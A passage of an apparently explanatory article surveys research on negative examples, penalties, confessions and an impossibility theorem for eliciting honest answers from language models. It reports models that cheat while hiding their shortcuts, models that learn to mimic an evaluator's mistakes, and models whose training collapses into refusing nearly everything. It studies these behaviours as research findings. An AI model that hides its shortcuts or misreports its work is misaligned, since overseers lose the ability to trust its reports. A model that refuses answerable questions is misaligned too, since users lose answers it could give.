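| Salt water | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

The first copy alone would choose "salt water", but the difference favors "table salt".

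On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the base model Mistral 7B scored 60%. Fine-tuning it on 6,615 right answers raised the score to 66%, and adding a copy of the model trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came as the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 256. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the right answers added less than one point on average. The gain was similar when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy trained on right answers with the base model.

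The most useful negatives were *near misses*, plausible wrong answers to the same question. Wrong answers taken from other science questions helped less. Even unrelated phrases such as "is playing the piano" raised accuracy to 70%. Such phrases can hardly teach the model that a scientific claim is false, so part of the benefit must come from something else. For example, subtracting the second copy's score may remove a preference for common wording.

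A few hundred wrong answers also can't supply the missing facts for 1,172 new test questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge, and that the negative examples taught it to separate true answers from plausible ones. The copy trained only on wrong answers supports this, because training raised the probability it gave to wrong answers on new questions and lowered the probability it gave to right ones. Training on right answers had hardly lowered the probability of wrong ones.

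The copy may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a language model wrote its wrong endings. The method raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 83% to 96%. The experiment shows that negative examples help a model choose between given answers, but not that they make its own writing more truthful, because the method can't easily generate text.

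### When a penalty silences a model

The penalty formula gives the best strategy for a model that knows its chance of being right. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradual training with the same rule can produce a model that refuses almost everything.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mix of easy and hard questions in which answering every question would lose points on average. The model had to choose between answering and refusing at the first token. On 500 easy questions not used in training, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the probability of answering stayed at 1.000.

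The collapse can happen because the model uses some of the same parts to answer different questions. Suppose the probability of answering is σ(v), where v is a score that training adjusts. A penalty on a hard question lowers v for easy questions too. The slope of σ(v) is σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the probability is 50% but about 0.008 when it is 0.8%. Training often includes a *KL term*, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. The effects of the reward and the KL term on v both shrink in proportion to the slope, so neither can quickly change a model that has almost stopped answering.

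The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse because a silent model loses no points. A developer who watched only this number would see steady improvement. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and didn't recover until more than 6,000 steps later.

Comparing each answer with its group can make the problem worse by canceling the size of the penalty. Suppose a group has four refusals and one wrong answer that scores −λ. The average is −λ/5 and the standard deviation is 2λ/5. The training method subtracts the average from the wrong answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −2 for any λ. One right answer among four refusals gets +2. So when answers are rare, the training acts as if the penalty were 1, and the threshold becomes 50%, even with a penalty of 4.5, which should have set it at 82%.

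TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so this distortion didn't affect it. Che and colleagues also think that answering may not have scored worse on average than refusing on its training data, which came with web pages. But *KARL* (2026) describes over-abstention that starts early in training and can't be reversed, with the same three rewards, including the penalty of 1. Once every response in a group is a refusal, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning.

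Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right with probability q, the best report is c = q. The developer applies the threshold t only after training. In the small model, with α = 2, this raised the share of questions it would answer from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

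The number α has to be above 1. If the score only measured confidence, a model that was right 30% of the time would lose an average of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 points even if it correctly reported 30% confidence. It could lose nothing by getting every question wrong and reporting zero confidence.

These experiments used one family of models on short factual questions, and the researchers chose the mixture to cause the collapse. They also used a linear classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they haven't shown that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

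### Other side effects

Training on pairwise comparisons can also distort a model's probabilities. DPO's loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) applied one form of Bradley-Terry training to models that already predicted the outcomes of events accurately. The total probability they gave to events that don't occur rose from 0.8% to about 40%. Training the same starting model on the same comparisons with another objective kept that total at or below 1.4%.

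The distorted model's top prediction was correct nearly as often as before, so testing only that prediction would not reveal the problem. But the model now gave far more probability to events that don't occur, so a detector that flagged improbable statements would be much less useful.

Negative examples can also expose a model to text that its developers want to suppress. In a 2023 experiment, Fabien Roger found that a language model can reproduce text that appeared in its training only as negative examples. If developers penalize a model for repeating a false rumor, the training data still contain the rumor's wording, and the model may learn it. The documents that Slocum and colleagues marked as false had a similar effect, but their model was trained to predict the false claims, while Roger's was trained against producing the text.

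### Rewarding a model for admitting misconduct

If developers penalize a model for admitting that it cheated, it can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by admitting less. OpenAI's *confession* training tries to remove the incentive to admit less. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 went through ordinary reward training, but in 25% of cases it performed a task and then trained on a separate report of whether it had followed OpenAI's safety policy.

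In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the design to an anonymous tip line, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. The confession earns a reward only for honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward it got for the task. They hypothesize that this will lead to maximally honest confessions.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that the confession method works without labels for whether the model followed an instruction. Training rewards the model for giving a structured account, supported by evidence, of what it believes it did. According to OpenAI, this works because a truthful account is generally easier to produce than a convincing false one.

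Reporting its own conduct honestly is a different task for a model than recognizing factual errors, because the evidence about its conduct is often in the work it has just produced. A model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital would not be lying if it said so, and would have no lie to confess. The training still depends on a judgment of which reports are honest, so a false report that convinced the grader would earn the same reward as a true one.

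When training instead discourages admissions, a model may mention a smaller share of its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

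In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized model had received negative examples of admitting shortcuts, and it learned to admit them less often.

### Perfect labels can fit two rules

The problems described so far come from wrong labels or badly designed rewards. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider the case where every label is right. In one example, a model learns to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss some subtle flaws in other code.

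| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Model that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, in training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious flaw, in training | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle flaw, after training | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The table assumes that the honest model has noticed the subtle flaw. The other model is what Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*. It gives the answer that the evaluator would judge true, which during training is always the true answer. Both models get the highest possible reward, so the labels can't separate them.

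Their impossibility theorem generalizes this example. Suppose that

- the reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess,
- the evaluator is always right in the training situations but wrong in some other situation, and
- the training method is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in the training situations.

An indifferent method may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model, because the simulator performs optimally throughout training. When the evaluator is wrong, the simulator repeats the mistake even if it has the information to avoid it.

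More labels of the same kind don't help, whether they mark truths or falsehoods. The probe that Jayabahu fitted only to conversations with allies had the same problem.

A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, every model that performs optimally must be the simulator. This holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the circumstances and the answer affects only the reward. Random mistakes do less harm, because a model can't predict them and may still perform optimally by giving its own best guess.

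The framework makes the developer's task easier by assuming that the model and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of them, and that the evaluator makes the best possible use of the available evidence. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. They prove that a sufficiently capable model with enough information gives true answers whenever it is honest, so rewarding truth is a sensible way to encourage honesty. But a reward can depend only on what the evaluator can observe.

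### Replies to the theorem

The theorem proves that no such method is certain to succeed, but it does not prove that such methods will usually fail. In practice, gradient descent also reaches some models more easily than others with the same reward, a tendency known as *inductive bias*.

It is unclear which model this bias favors. The simulator has to predict where the engineer makes mistakes, which may be harder to learn than using its own estimate of the truth. But pretraining on human text gives a model extensive training in predicting human judgments. The earlier finding that fine-tuning on true answers carries over to new topics is encouraging, although people could check the answers on those topics too.

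Developers could also use interpretability methods to get feedback from inside the model, as Friedl and colleagues suggest. The theorem covers only feedback based on behavior, and two models that give identical answers may compute them differently. But researchers must first find out which internal signal represents the model's belief. A probe fitted only to cases that people can check may learn to track what people would say. Probes can do better when the training data separate truth from other properties, as Jayabahu's probe did once its data included conversations with rivals.

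The same idea applies to choosing training questions. Developers could plant subtle flaws in code and keep a record of them. The simulator in the example would lose points for calling this code correct, while an honest model that noticed the flaws would not. Negative examples are especially valuable here because they identify false statements that the unaided evaluator would have accepted.

A model could still learn to predict the judgments of an engineer who has the record of planted flaws. It would make mistakes only on flaws that are neither in the record nor visible to the engineer. Better instruments can reduce these cases. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers could only infer until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Each improvement eliminates some wrong rules, but the theorem still applies as long as the evaluator is wrong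 somewhere.

### Whether prohibitions are better than preferences

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences. In his view, no finite set of examples can specify what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on the reader, the purpose and many qualities at once. He argues that errors are discrete and can be checked independently. For example, one can verify that Paris is not the capital of Germany. Each prohibition removes some bad answers, and after enough of them almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

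Cheng's paper has no new experiments but cites several existing ones. In one, researchers penalized wrong solutions to math problems without rewarding right ones, and the results matched those of standard reward training. Cheng argues that pretraining has already made good answers probable, so suppressing the bad ones is enough. Hamdan and Yuret's results fit this explanation, since a few hundred wrong answers improved their model more than thousands of right ones.

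But both results concern problems for which the model already had useful knowledge and the researchers had an answer key. Cheng's claim that errors are finite and easy to check is much less convincing for facts in general. Every country has one capital, or a few, but the number of possible wrong answers is huge. A single rule against false statements would cover them all, but a model can follow that rule only if it can already recognize falsehoods. Friedl and colleagues' theorem matters most for the errors that an evaluator can't check.

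Prohibitions also don't accumulate as neatly in a neural network as they do in logic. Cheng writes that a new prohibition never allows something that an earlier one ruled out. But training changes weights that all answers share, so a penalty on "Sydney" can make "Melbourne" more probable, even after an earlier penalty made it less probable. In Che and colleagues' experiment, penalties on hard questions suppressed right answers to easy ones.

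The comparison with preferences is also less clear than Cheng suggests, because every preference pair contains a rejected answer. DPO's weak result on CRAG therefore doesn't show that purely positive training fails. The best method on that benchmark both penalized wrong answers and rewarded right ones.

Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive preferences, but would teach factual accuracy through prohibitions. That can work when a model already tends to give true answers, but for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, each prohibition rules out only one of many wrong answers.
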